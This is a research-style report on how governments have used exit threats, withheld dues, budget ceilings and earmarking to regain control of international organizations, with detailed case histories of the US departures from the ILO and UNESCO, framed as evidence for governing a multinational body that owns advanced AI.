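# How Member States Have Tried to Regain Control of International Organizations, and Whether the Same Tools Would Work on a Body with Decisive AI

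## How governments control international organizations, and how control slips

Political scientists define an international organization as a body that at least three states have created by treaty and that has its own permanent staff. This includes the World Health Organization (WHO) and the African Union but excludes the G7, which is an informal club of rich countries. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who study how states leave international organizations, put their number at 534 in a 2026 explainer for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers.

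Governments create international organizations, fund them and vote in them, but staff do the work. Sometimes a government decides that an organization has drifted, meaning that its work, spending or politics has moved away from what that government wants. Governments have responded by leaving, refusing to pay, capping budgets, tying their money to particular purposes and, in the lending institutions, using their influence as shareholders. Examples run from the US exit from the International Labour Organization in the 1970s to President Trump's announcement in January 2026 that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Researchers have proposed organizations through which several states would jointly own the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Members of such an organization would want to know whether they could regain control of it, and the closest evidence is what happened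 when governments tried this with other organizations.

### Who decides and who pays

Most international organizations have an assembly, a board, an executive head and a staff. Every member state has a seat in the assembly, which meets every year or every few years to set policy and approve the budget. The board is smaller, meets more often and supervises the organization between assemblies. Member states vote in both the assembly and the board, which are called the governing bodies. The executive head, with a title such as director-general or secretary-general, runs the organization day to day and directs the permanent staff. The head and staff make up the secretariat.

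The money comes in two forms. Assessed contributions are dues that members must pay under a fixed scale, and they fund the regular budget. Voluntary contributions are any other money that members, foundations or companies choose to give.

Organizations differ most in how they count votes. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote, and a budget decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *United Nations Issues* notes that such votes are rare. Dues, however, vary widely. According to a United Nations table for 2025 to 2027, the United States is assessed 22% of the regular budget, China 20.004%, the United Kingdom 3.991%, France 3.858% and Russia 2.094%, so five of the 193 members are responsible for about 52%. The General Assembly resolution behind those figures, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses*,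 puts Albania's share at 0.010% and Andorra's at 0.004%. The General Assembly also set a minimum share of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%, with a lower maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which lends for development, allocate votes largely according to how much money each member contributes. Small states feared this arrangement from the start. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, describes the bargain made in 1944, when governments met at Bretton Woods to design the IMF. The Western powers claimed the larger votes, and in return the small states got a right to leave. An adviser to the US State Department reasoned that the states with the most votes would restrain themselves if they knew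 the small states could leave.

The same trade appears across founding treaties. Daßler and colleagues found exit clauses in 41% of treaties that require unanimous decisions, which give every member a veto, 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state, and 77% of those with weighted votes. So the right to leave began largely as protection for weaker states. The exits that worry organizations most today, however, come from the United States, the largest payer.

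### Why control slips

Political scientists describe the relation between governments and a secretariat with the principal-agent idea, borrowed from economics. A principal hands a task to an agent who can do it better or more cheaply, but the principal cannot see everything the agent does. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, applied the idea to international organizations in 2006. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal must be able to take back. Independent action that the principal does not want is called "slack". Slack can be shirking, when the agent makes as little effort as possible, or slippage, when the agent moves policy toward its own preferences.

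A loose mandate does not by itself produce slack. Hawkins and colleagues cite the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence but had little real freedom because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. Control slips where nobody watches that closely, and close monitoring is hard to arrange in most organizations.

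One reason is that the staff know more than the delegates. The secretariat drafts the agenda, the budget proposal and most of the reports by which members judge its work, and a small country's diplomat may have a dozen organizations to follow. Hiring rules also seem to matter. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) compared sixteen UN institutions and found two combinations of features associated with slack. Both included staffing rules that favour the secretariat. One added wide access for outside parties, and the other added broad powers and a vague mandate.

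Heldt and colleagues could not observe slack directly. They inferred it when members hired an evaluator, set up a monitoring committee, or cut the budget or staff. They concede that members also cut budgets for other reasons. Their finding therefore shows where members acted as if they had lost control, not necessarily where they had lost it.

Another obstacle is that a large group of governments has to agree that something is wrong, and on what to do about it, before anyone can correct a secretariat. If the members are divided, the staff will usually have some of them on their side.

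Member states gain unequally from supervising an organization's spending. The UN's regular budget for 2024 was $3.6 billion. A cut of one tenth would save the United States about $79 million a year, while a country that pays the minimum contribution would save $3,600. That is too little to justify sending even one official to argue for the cut, and if the country receives services from the organization, it has good reason to oppose the cut. Supervision therefore falls to a few large contributors, who can easily be outvoted.

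Hawkins and colleagues conclude that effective controls are not inherently harder to design for international organizations than for domestic agencies, and that member states have put more effort into controlling some organizations than others.

### Two kinds of drift

The principal-agent idea fits complaints about *secretariat drift* much better than complaints about *majority drift*. In secretariat drift, the head and staff depart from what the members in general want. In majority drift, the staff do what most members voted for, but the members that pay the most object to how the majority votes. Hawkins and colleagues record both complaints. Some critics see organizations as Frankenstein's monsters that have slipped their restraints, while others think new masters have hijacked bodies that once served their creators.

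The difference matters because each tool affects particular people, and a budget cut affects the secretariat. If the secretariat drifted, the cut affects the people who can change course, and other members may well support it. If the majority of member states drifted, the staff lose their jobs over decisions they had no power to make, while the governments that made those decisions lose rather little.

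Scholars also confuse slippage by the secretariat with majority drift. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine as a full member, and the United States stopped paying its dues. Heldt and colleagues treat the admission as slippage by the secretariat. Yet by their own account Russia and the African and Arab states supported it, and member states decide on admissions, so even a secretariat wholly loyal to Washington could not have voted in their place. The case is one of majority drift, which makes it much less surprising that withholding money did not reverse the decision.

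The complaining state may be the one whose preferences changed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found that states that withdraw have often become outliers among members in their preferences. The quarrel over the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, can be read as the court overstepping or as US preferences changing. Several US administrations blocked the appointment of judges on the ground that the court had exceeded its mandate. Heldt and colleagues accept that description, but they mention in a footnote the rival view that the Trump administration wanted something different from its predecessors and set out to paralyse the court. Below, "drift" means a gap between an organization and some of its members, whichever side caused it.

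### Exit, voice and the tools

In *Exit and voice*, the economist Albert Hirschman (2008) distinguishes two responses open to a dissatisfied member: exit, which is withdrawing from the relationship, and voice, which is trying to improve it through communication. Members of international organizations use voice nearly all the time. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) lists debating, voting, consensus-building and backroom deals among the everyday forms of voice, and argues that states turn to exit as brinkmanship once these have failed.

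Exit and voice also work together. *The Exit vs. Voice Option*, a study of Sweden's participation in six international organizations, argues that the mere threat of exit strengthens voice because it implies a sanction. Other members can safely ignore a complaint from a state they expect to stay whatever happens.

Governments have used five main tools:

- Exit threat and exit. A state says that it will leave, and may then give formal notice. Most organizations impose a notice period of six months to a year, during which the state can still change its mind.
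- Withholding. A state remains a member but refuses to pay some or all of its assessed contributions.
- Budget ceilings. The main payers persuade the governing bodies to let the budget rise only with inflation (zero real growth), or not at all in money terms (zero nominal growth), so that inflation shrinks it every year.
- Earmarking. A donor gives voluntary money that the secretariat may spend only on a purpose, place or project the donor names.
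- Shareholder pressure. Large members of the IMF and the World Bank use their weighted votes, and their power to refuse new capital, to obtain changes in policy.

In practice, states can leave international organizations more easily than the formal rules imply. Where a founding treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers only narrow grounds for leaving, such as the consent of all parties or a fundamental change of circumstances. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write in Good Authority that they know of no organization that has refused to let a member leave.

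### When a threat should work

Comparing an exit threat against one organization with a funding freeze against another requires some measure. The rough one below was made for this report and does not come from a published study.

Suppose a state pays a share *s* of an organization's budget *B*. If it leaves, other donors can replace a fraction *r* of its money within the notice period. The people who decide the disputed policy believe, with probability *p*, that the state will really go. The loss they should expect is then *p* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *B*. Let *V* be what the disputed policy is worth to them, in the same money. They give way when

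*p* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *B* > *V*

Suppose an organization has a budget of $200 million and one member pays a quarter of it, or $50 million. If that member left, other donors could replace 40% of its contribution, leaving a shortfall of $30 million. If the decision makers value the disputed policy at $10 million a year, they should give way once they think the chance that the member will leave is above one in three, but keep the policy if they think it is one in ten.

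The threat is believable, and *p* high, only if leaving would hurt the state less than the drift does. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in their 2025 work that after a state exits, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Approval at home can offset some of this harm, since some voters like to see their government leave.

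Past threats to withdraw give a rough starting value for *p*, the chance that a state would leave if the others refused its demands. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write in their 2026 brief that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of these threats. But that 90% includes threats that succeeded. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which national postal services deliver one another's mail. He obtained lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. One in ten is therefore best read as a minimum for *p*, because some states that got what they wanted might have left if refused.

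The postal case also shows a weakness in the device. The other members presumably feared disruption of mail to and from the United States, and American dues were minor by comparison. When a state brings a market, territory or technology that the others need, the loss is larger than *s* × *B*.

The formula's second weakness is that it treats the deciders as if they bore the financial loss themselves. In majority drift they mostly do not, which may help explain why UNESCO let Washington's one-year notice of withdrawal run out in 1984. An organization with its own income has even less to fear, because *r* approaches 1 and the left-hand side approaches zero however credible the threat. This possibility becomes pressing for a body that could earn money from powerful AI.

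The other tools change this calculation. When a state withholds money, the organization doesn't need to guess at *p*, because the money has already stopped. A budget ceiling usually needs the consent of other members, so it spreads the pressure over the whole budget and prevents another donor from filling the gap in the regular budget. Earmarking doesn't depend on a threat, since the donor pays for the activity it wants. A large shareholder can sometimes block a decision outright, in which case *V* hardly matters.

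### Four questions for each episode

Whether the formula is any use depends on what happened, and four questions make the episodes comparable.

We can judge member states' attempts to regain control by changes that can be checked, such as a new rule, a smaller budget or a different director-general. A promise to review working methods is weaker evidence, and organizations under pressure make many such promises.

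A concession during the notice period for withdrawal suggests that the threat to leave had force in itself, but a reform ten years later may owe more to a new executive head or a change of government in the state that left.

The hardest of the four questions is how much the tool caused. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO, the Western military alliance, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas credit the threat with speeding up the other members' increases in military spending. But the allies had already agreed on the spending target, 2% of national income, in 2014. The threat therefore explains at most the acceleration, and Russia's seizure of Crimea, also in 2014, is a rival explanation for that.

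A state that leaves an international organization loses reputation and influence, and the organization has to cut programmes. The Better World Campaign, which lobbies for US support of the UN, estimates that Washington set out to cancel about $2 billion in dues and voluntary funding in 2025. It reports that the UN then cut its peacekeeping budget for 2025–2026 by 15% and the number of troops by 25%. The group has an interest in stressing the damage, but the countries that host peacekeepers had little say in the dispute and bore much of the harm.

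## The United States leaves the International Labour Organization and returns, 1970–1980

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets international standards on working conditions and workers' rights. The victors of the First World War founded it in 1919, and the United States joined in 1934. It is the only UN agency in which governments share the vote with workers and employers, an arrangement called tripartism. Each member sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government and one each for the country's workers and employers, and each delegate votes independently. The American workers' delegate came from the AFL-CIO, the national federation of trade unions, whose president in the 1970s was the fiercely anti-communist George Meany.

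### A Soviet appointment and the first cut in dues

David Morse, an American, directed the ILO's secretariat from 1948 to 1970. *The Will to Develop Isn't Enough* (Williams 2020), a history based on US and Indian archives, recounts that in April 1970 the Soviet ambassador in Geneva pressed Morse to appoint a Soviet citizen, Pavel Astapenko, as an assistant director-general before leaving office. She pointed out that every other UN secretariat had a Soviet citizen near the top, but Morse refused. US officials had backed his British successor, Wilfred Jenks, because they thought he was the candidate least likely to make such an appointment, but Jenks appointed Astapenko within two months of taking office.

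Meany testified against the ILO in the House of Representatives, and Congress withheld half of the 1970 US contribution, about $3.7 million, and all of the 1971 contribution, $7.8 million. The executive branch thought members were obliged to pay. Some later developments suited the US government. According to *UNESCO and the ILO* (Allen, 1985), a Mexican with US support defeated a Soviet candidate to chair the Governing Body, the ILO's board, and delegates spent less time on disputes unrelated to labour. Labor Secretary John Dunlop wrote a paper on the episode for President Ford, which Seidman (1975) forwarded in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for Economic Affairs (Seidman) to President Ford*. Dunlop called the cut-off "mildly successful" in reducing political attacks, but added that many countries thought the United States had broken its treaty obligations.

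### The notice of 1975

The effect lasted only a few years. In June 1974 the conference voted 224 to none, with 122 abstentions, to condemn Israel for racial discrimination and for violating trade union rights in the occupied territories. No expert body had yet examined the charges. The conference also condemned Chile while an ILO investigation of that country was still under way, and refused to adopt a report that criticized the Soviet Union over forced labour. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as an observer. The US and Israeli delegations walked out, and within two weeks the House voted to suspend the US contribution.

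The 1970 quarrel was over a decision by the secretariat, but this one arose mostly from majority drift. Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, likewise attributes the resolutions to the member states. Beigbeder worked for a UN agency and wrote in a personal capacity.

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave notice in early November 1975. The ILO's constitution required two years' notice, and his letter made four complaints:

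- Erosion of tripartism. Governments increasingly controlled the delegates who were supposed to speak for workers and employers.
- Selective concern for human rights. The conference pursued some countries for breaking ILO conventions on freedom of association and forced labour and excused others, above all in the Soviet bloc.
- Disregard of due process. Delegates condemned countries without using the ILO's own procedures for establishing the facts.
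- Politicization. Delegates spent the conference's time on relations between states, which were the business of the UN.

The complaint about tripartism was the oldest and the hardest to satisfy. Beigbeder notes that the ILO had seated delegates from state-controlled unions since 1927, when it accepted those of Fascist Italy, and that the United States had gone along with this. An independent inquiry in 1954 concluded that a strict test of autonomy might exclude the worker and employer delegates of a large proportion of members. The ILO had accepted delegates who were not independent in order to keep its membership nearly universal.

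Kissinger did not want to leave the ILO. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) shows him explaining the plan to the UN secretary-general, Kurt Waldheim, six weeks before the letter of notice went out. He said that the unions would get Congress to cut off all the money if the government gave no notice, but that Meany would let it keep paying for two more years if it did. He called notice "our best way to stay in" and expected it to put off the decision until early 1977. Dunlop's paper added that only formal notice could fix a date after which the United States would owe no more dues. Dunlop also warned that some members might think the letter was a bluff.

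The withdrawal notice left open the possibility that the United States would stay. In a passage that Carter quoted in *International Labor Organization Statement by the President*, the United States said it did not want or expect to leave but was "in fact prepared to depart". White House press guidance, now in the Ford Presidential Library, described the notice as "not irrevocable".

### Two years without a deal

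Even after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, the House voted in April 1976 against $25 million for eighteen months of ILO dues. The Ford administration had wanted the dues paid, to encourage reform rather than punish the organization.

In Geneva the Western governments coordinated better than before, and political resolutions became rarer. The main test was the conference of June 1977. A British government note of that year, *The United States and the ILO*, lists three American aims for it: an end to ILO follow-up on the 1974 resolution against Israel, a change to Article 17 of the conference's rules to screen out political resolutions that bypassed the procedures, and progress on the ILO's structure. The Americans achieved none of these in full. The director-general, by now Francis Blanchard of France, replied on the first point that he had to follow up every resolution for five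 years.

A vote at the ILO is valid only if enough delegates vote for or against, and abstentions do not count. The proposal to screen resolutions received 134 votes for and 2 against, but failed because 219 delegates abstained. The annual report on members' compliance with the conventions they had ratified was not adopted for the same reason, with 137 votes for, none against and 197 abstentions. The Arab and socialist countries organized the abstentions, with support from most developing countries.

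The nine governments of the European Communities then asked President Carter to extend the withdrawal notice to cover the 1978 conference, which the ILO's legal adviser considered permissible. Tindemans (1977) wrote on their behalf in *International Labor Organization Letter to the President from Prime Minister Leo Tindemans*. The governments shared the American complaints and thought they could get Article 17 amended, but they warned that reform "might well be impossible" without the United States.

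The Departments of Labor and Commerce wanted to leave, while Carter's secretary of state and national security adviser wanted to wait another year. But the AFL-CIO and the US Chamber of Commerce had already decided to pull out their delegates, which would have left only government officials in the American delegation. According to press reports that Beigbeder collected, Carter also needed support for his energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties. Williams found a note Carter wrote in the same weeks, reminding his staff that the administration needed the unions on other issues.

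American policy toward the WHO supports this domestic explanation. In May 1978 the WHO's assembly condemned Israel's medical services in the occupied territories and ignored the favourable comments of its own experts. Carter's envoy had thanked the WHO for its work two weeks earlier. The United States did not threaten to leave the organization, where the unions had no delegate to withdraw.

On 1 November 1977, President Carter announced that the ILO had not taken the necessary corrective measures and that the United States was ready to return once it did (Carter, *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership*, 1977). US membership ended five days later. The other members may have underestimated *p*, the chance that the United States would really leave, because they were negotiating with a State Department that wanted to stay, while the man who could force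 the exit was in the AFL-CIO.

### What the missing quarter cost

The United States had been paying 25% of the ILO's budget, so its departure left a shortfall of $42.3 million in the $169 million budget for 1978 and 1979. Blanchard cut $36.6 million and asked the remaining members to make up the other $5.7 million. By June 1978 thirty of them had promised about $6.7 million, including $1 million each from Japan and Iraq. These promises equaled 16% of the shortfall, which reduced the net loss to about a fifth of the budget.

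The ILO abolished 110 posts, out of a staff of about 2,600. It closed its well-regarded *Legislative Series* and nearly eliminated its training publications. It also put off a meeting of its African advisory committee until 1980 and reduced its regional services and European branch offices. A weaker dollar added to the strain of the US exit. The budget assumed that a dollar would buy 2.51 Swiss francs, but by August 1978 it bought 1.74, so the ILO needed another $22.5 million to keep the budget's real value.

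People in Geneva also feared that other countries would follow the United States out. *Death of the ILO* (Moonman, 1978), an article in the British weekly *The Spectator*, described delegations that saw no future for the organization. No other country left. Beigbeder reports that Israel stayed because it feared the Arab states would block its readmission.

### What changed while the United States was out

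In June 1978 Libya and Syria proposed another resolution condemning Israel. It failed for lack of a quorum, as the American proposal had a year before. Most Western delegates abstained, but so did those of Zaire, Ivory Coast, Sierra Leone, Malawi, Mexico and Venezuela. Beigbeder calls it the first such defeat in any UN agency in recent years. He thinks the US exit played a part, along with weariness at the politics and some delegates' objections to the comparison with apartheid. Sources disagree on whether an Arab resolution was introduced in June 1979, but none passed. *U.S. Rejoins the ILO*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report, mentions the rejection of one, while Allen writes that none was introduced.

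The clearest rule change was the secret ballot the ILO introduced in 1979. Delegates would use it to elect the conference president, and whenever ninety delegates or the chair of the government, worker or employer group asked for it. It let a delegate from a state-run union vote against his government without the government knowing, though it could not make the union independent. The ILO also opened investigations of human rights violations in several countries, including the Soviet Union. It was still negotiating the amendment to Article 17.

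Carter announced the return on 13 February 1980. His *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization* (1980) gave four reasons, which matched the four complaints: steps to strengthen the independence of worker and employer delegates, the human rights investigations, firmer due process and less politicization. He did not claim that the conference had repealed the 1974 resolution or ended the PLO's observer status. The AFL-CIO supported the decision, as did the US Council of the International Chamber of Commerce, which had taken over the employers' seat from the Chamber of Commerce, which had favoured leaving.

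The secret ballot and the Soviet investigation were the stronger grounds because they can be checked. Due process was a weaker ground, and Allen reported in 1985 that it still worried the US government. On politicization, the conference adopted a disarmament resolution in 1981 that critics thought had nothing to do with the ILO's purpose, and the US government delegation voted for it.

### Did leaving do it?

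Allen calls the withdrawal the catalyst for reform and writes that many professionals in international labour judged it a success. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include the ILO among the three withdrawals they study closely in their 2025 book, which presents exit as a costly way to negotiate institutional change. The timing supports this view. The notice period produced almost no verifiable changes, and a resolution of the kind that had passed easily in 1974 failed seven months after the exit. The European governments had predicted that reform might be impossible without the United States, but some took place in its absence.

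One argument for crediting the allies with the reforms is that no American could vote in 1978 or 1979. Other members abstained on the Libyan and Syrian resolution and adopted the secret ballot. The Europeans had promised in September 1977, before the United States left, to keep working for reform. Beigbeder doubted that the American "empty chair" had reformed anything, but he was writing before the secret ballot and the American return.

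I don't think these two accounts exclude each other. The allies had the same aims in June 1977, when the Americans were still present, and lost. After the exit they could offer wavering members the prospect of the largest contributor's return, and Allen credits the withdrawal with uniting the Western Europeans. Nobody can know whether one more conference under notice, which is all the allies had asked for, would have been enough.

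A change of administration explains much less, because Ford gave the notice but Carter both left and returned. *Need for U.S. Objectives in the International Labor Organization* (1977), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, found that US agencies had taken steps to improve their participation only after the notice. Allen concedes that he cannot separate the effect of the exit from that of a better-prepared delegation after 1980. But that delegation was absent for the votes of 1978 and 1979, so it can explain only why the gains lasted. The secret ballot, for example, had its first important uses in 1983, when delegates adopted the compliance report and defeated another Arab resolution on Israel.

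The episode is also a partial exception to the expectation that cutting funding does little against majority drift. The majority could give up its position easily. A resolution on Israel in a labour organization mattered to its sponsors but very little to most of the countries that had voted for it, and a moderate number of abstentions was enough to defeat one.

The withdrawal mainly hurt the ILO. Williams argues that it deprived the organization of funds, and that the ILO came back under American control, weaker and facing years of gradual budget cuts. The United States lost its vote for twenty-seven months, but Beigbeder found no evidence that the Soviet Union gained influence in its absence.

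### The lesson carried to UNESCO

Dunlop had hoped that giving the ILO notice of withdrawal would also make other UN agencies more open to American reforms. Beigbeder saw no such effect by 1979, and suspected that the agencies had concluded from the ILO's survival that they did not need to accept those reforms. The Reagan administration used the same method when it gave UNESCO notice of withdrawal in December 1983. It listed a few grievances, including politicization, and gave UNESCO the notice period to correct them.

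Allen, a new law graduate rather than an official, expected leaving UNESCO to bring improvements as leaving the ILO had, with the budget improving first. He also saw reasons why it might work less well. The ILO exit had extra force because the United States had never before left a UN agency, and the government had shown goodwill while it was out by giving about $250,000 to an ILO technical programme. A large part of the State Department's complaint about UNESCO was that the secretariat had come to dominate the governing bodies, and delegates could not fix that by abstaining. Allen thought fixing UNESCO's management would take longer than the United States could reasonably stay away.

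## UNESCO's quarrel with Washington and London, 1974–1985

UNESCO was founded in 1945 to promote peace through education, science and culture. Each member state has one vote in its General Conference, which normally meets every two years. Its 51-member Executive Board meets at least twice a year, and its secretariat is in Paris. In the early 1980s the United States paid 25% of the assessed contributions.

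By then the United States could seldom assemble a majority. Western countries fell from 39% of UNESCO's members in 1946 to 17% in 1984, while African and Arab states rose from 18% to 39%. These figures come from GAO's *Improvements Needed In UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984), an audit that two House committees requested.

### Israel and the first suspension of dues

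In 1974 the General Conference refused to let Israel join the European regional group. In a dispute over Israeli excavations in Jerusalem, it also told the secretariat to withhold assistance from Israel. Congress suspended US payments. In 1976 the conference admitted Israel to the European group, and the United States began paying again.

Withholding money had helped win a concession from a hostile majority, though a boycott of UNESCO by Western artists and scholars added to the pressure. Most members gave up nothing by making the concession, and it was incomplete. *IPC Meeting on UNESCO, November 9, 1984, 2:00 P.M* (Hill, 1984), a collection of State Department papers on the later withdrawal, includes a December 1983 memorandum in which Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary of state for international organizations, still complained of sanctions against Israel.

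### The new information order

During the 1970s developing countries complained that a few Western agencies supplied most of the world's foreign news and covered poor countries mainly when something went wrong there. They called for a New World Information and Communication Order, in which news would flow more evenly. A UNESCO commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride reported on the idea in 1980. Supporters of the new order wanted training for journalists and better equipment for broadcasters in poor countries. Western publishers feared that governments would use it to license reporters and control what they wrote.

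Newell called the plan a real threat to press freedom and thought Western diplomats could win only occasional tactical retreats. Congress had already required the government to stop funding UNESCO if the agency took certain actions against the press. In June 1984 the US National Commission for UNESCO, which Congress had created to connect American organizations with the agency, said that UNESCO had taken no such action and that the 1983 conference had generally favoured the Western position.

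The commission opposed withdrawal, and many of its members worked with UNESCO, so it wasn't neutral. But Newell's memorandum doesn't name any press restriction that UNESCO had adopted. He objected to what he expected the majority to do, predicting that supporters of the new order would keep advocating repression of a free press.

### Who wanted a bigger budget

UNESCO's regular budget grew from $130.5 million for 1973–74 to $374.4 million for 1984–85. GAO could not obtain the price data needed to work out how much of this was inflation. The immediate quarrel was over the 1984–85 budget. The director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, proposed real programme growth of 6.1%, more than any other UN agency. The United States wanted zero real growth throughout the UN system, and it calculated that the true figure was closer to 10% because M'Bow had left several items out of the comparison.

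The secretariat had also changed how it converted francs into dollars. Its three previous budgets had used the January rate, which in 1983 was 6.70 francs to the dollar. This time it used the 1982 average of 6.45, which produced a higher dollar total.

The growth target came from the General Conference, not from M'Bow. In late 1982 the majority there wanted a larger budget and, over American opposition, told him to plan for growth of 4% to 6%. The secretariat then presented the increase in a way that made it hard to measure.

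In September 1983 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland proposed a budget ceiling of $360.6 million, which they considered zero real growth. The conference rejected it by 101 votes to 11, with 19 abstentions. It then adopted a Nordic compromise of $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1. M'Bow had strongly opposed the compromise before accepting it. None of the four co-sponsors joined the United States in voting against it.

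### M'Bow's secretariat and the boards that supervised it

M'Bow, a former education minister of Senegal, became director-general in 1974, and the conference reappointed him in 1980 for seven years. GAO found that he made most of the important decisions in the secretariat and many routine ones. He personally approved 480 to 600 contract extensions a year and more than 300 promotions in 1983. Until September 1984 he also appointed all professional staff. He left the post of deputy director-general vacant for nearly three years, and employees told GAO that routine decisions sometimes waited while he travelled.

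This arrangement depended heavily on staff contracts. By 1983 about 90% of the professional staff were on fixed terms, usually of two years, and the rules let M'Bow refuse a renewal without giving a reason. UNESCO granted no permanent appointments from 1980 through 1983.

GAO did not show that M'Bow abused this power. He usually followed his departments' advice on renewals, and in 1983 he chose 57 of 61 new professional staff from their shortlists. He told GAO that many of his staff avoided decisions and wanted him to make them. The secretariat objected that GAO had overstated his role, but a broad range of UNESCO officials agreed with GAO that he had centralized decisions.

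M'Bow also approved grants to member states. UNESCO's Participation Programme, which paid for projects that governments proposed outside the approved budget, gave out about $15 million in 1981–83. He had approved a further $7.6 million since 1979 from a special account for developing countries. More than half of the payments from that account were in cash, with little accounting for how recipients spent it. The account paid $17,800 to a member of the Executive Board for a fellowship, which M'Bow first refused and then allowed after the board's secretary pressed him. It also paid more than $166,000 toward delegates' travel to the General Conference.

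Newell accused M'Bow of using programme money and jobs to reward governments that supported him. GAO did not establish that motive, and the secretariat defended the travel payments as help for the poorest countries. But some of the people who were supposed to supervise M'Bow were receiving money he controlled.

Former officials, national delegates and academics told GAO that the Executive Board accepted the secretariat's budget without the information needed to judge it. GAO's examples support them. The board asked for a central evaluation unit in 1977 and the secretariat set one up the next year, but in 1984 UNESCO still had no effective way to tell whether its programmes worked. The official in charge of evaluation could name only one minor publication that an internal review had ended. The external auditors asked for better computer documentation three years in a row, but the secretariat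 did nothing and the board did not follow up.

A working group that M'Bow appointed found duplicated work in 57 of UNESCO's 186 subprogrammes. He sent the board the reports of four other working groups but withheld this one as an internal matter. The duplicated activities cost an estimated $11.5 million, about 3% of the regular budget. Cutting them all would have saved less than the $13.8 million gap between the budget UNESCO adopted and the one Washington had proposed.

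The audit therefore supports the complaint that the secretariat had drifted, but it also shows how much the member states contributed by mostly not using their authority to demand better budgets and evaluations. GAO took no position on whether the United States should leave.

### The notice year

Newell recommended withdrawal in December 1983, arguing that the United States could not change UNESCO substantially as a member and could get most of the benefits elsewhere. He acknowledged that Washington "could conceivably" rescind its notice of withdrawal if UNESCO changed, but wanted the resolve to leave to "remain firm". Unlike Kissinger, who had seen notice to the ILO as a way of staying in, Newell expected the United States to leave.

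Secretary of State George Shultz sent the notice to M'Bow on 28 December 1983, objecting to trends in UNESCO's management, policy and budget. *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, a collection of official documents on the exit, reproduces the constitutional rule that a notice takes effect on 31 December of the year after it is given. If Shultz had waited four days, the withdrawal would have taken effect at the end of 1985 instead of 1984.

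Had Washington given notice four days later, the General Conference would have met before the United States left. The conference's last session had ended in November 1983, and the next was due in autumn 1985. By giving notice in December, Washington chose a notice period with no regular session, and only the conference could adopt a new budget, change the programme or amend the constitution.

M'Bow replied on 18 January 1984 and put Shultz's letter before the Executive Board at its spring session. In April the Geneva Group, an informal coalition of the main Western donors, agreed with UNESCO's budget director to measure the 1986–87 budget against a fixed base of $391.2 million. This figure left out inflation and currency adjustments, so it differs from the total the conference had voted.

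The United States also withheld money. The rising dollar had left UNESCO with a surplus for 1981–83, because it received its dues in dollars and spent more than 60% of them in francs. On 2 May the US ambassador wrote that Washington would not pay its 1984 dues until UNESCO credited members with the $79.6 million it was still holding. UNESCO answered that it would return the money once it had settled its remaining bills, and later promised to do so in 1985.

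At the board's session in May, Britain submitted a paper proposing specific reforms. The board set up a temporary committee of thirteen members, including Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, to recommend improvements. M'Bow announced five working groups of staff and outside experts and filled the deputy's post on 1 June.

On 13 July Newell sent M'Bow what the State Department called detailed suggestions for concrete reform. The American demands that year included stronger governing bodies, a return to UNESCO's original work and some protection for the Western minority against major decisions it opposed.

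In September M'Bow gave his deputy and the head of administration the power to appoint staff below the senior level. The temporary committee reported on 3 October, and the board adopted its proposals by consensus. They covered recruitment, evaluation, the presentation of the budget and the board's supervision of the secretariat. The committee complained that some board members did not attend regularly and that most of the documents before the board reflected the secretariat's point of view and gave members no policy options.

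The board also recommended that M'Bow prepare the 1986–87 budget from the base the donors had negotiated in April, which meant no real growth. This was the most valuable concession of the year, although the conference still had to approve it.

In late November, a panel of Americans that the State Department had appointed to monitor UNESCO reported much discussion of reform but little concrete change. GAO, which published its audit on 30 November, thought it too early to know whether UNESCO would carry out the recommendations. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, wrote to Shultz that he might have favoured staying if the reform efforts had produced results. On 20 December Shultz confirmed the withdrawal. "Sufficient reform in 1984 would have caused a change in our view," he wrote to M'Bow, who received the letter on 4 January 1985, four days after American membership had ended.

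### A disputed bill and two more departures

The two sides disagreed about whether the United States still owed anything. Shultz wrote that UNESCO owed his government money, because American credits exceeded American debts. M'Bow asked four jurists whether the United States had to pay its 1985 dues of $43.1 million. Three thought it did, since the conference had approved a two-year budget while the United States was a member. The fourth thought the obligation ended with membership. When the conference drafted the exit clause in 1954, the American delegation proposed that a departing state pay for the whole budget period, but then dropped the proposal.

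In February 1985 the Executive Board invited the United States to return. It told M'Bow to cut staff and administrative costs and to seek voluntary contributions, and it recommended that no other member's dues rise to cover the loss. It also decided that a state lost its quota of staff posts when it left. UNESCO employed 143 Americans at the time.

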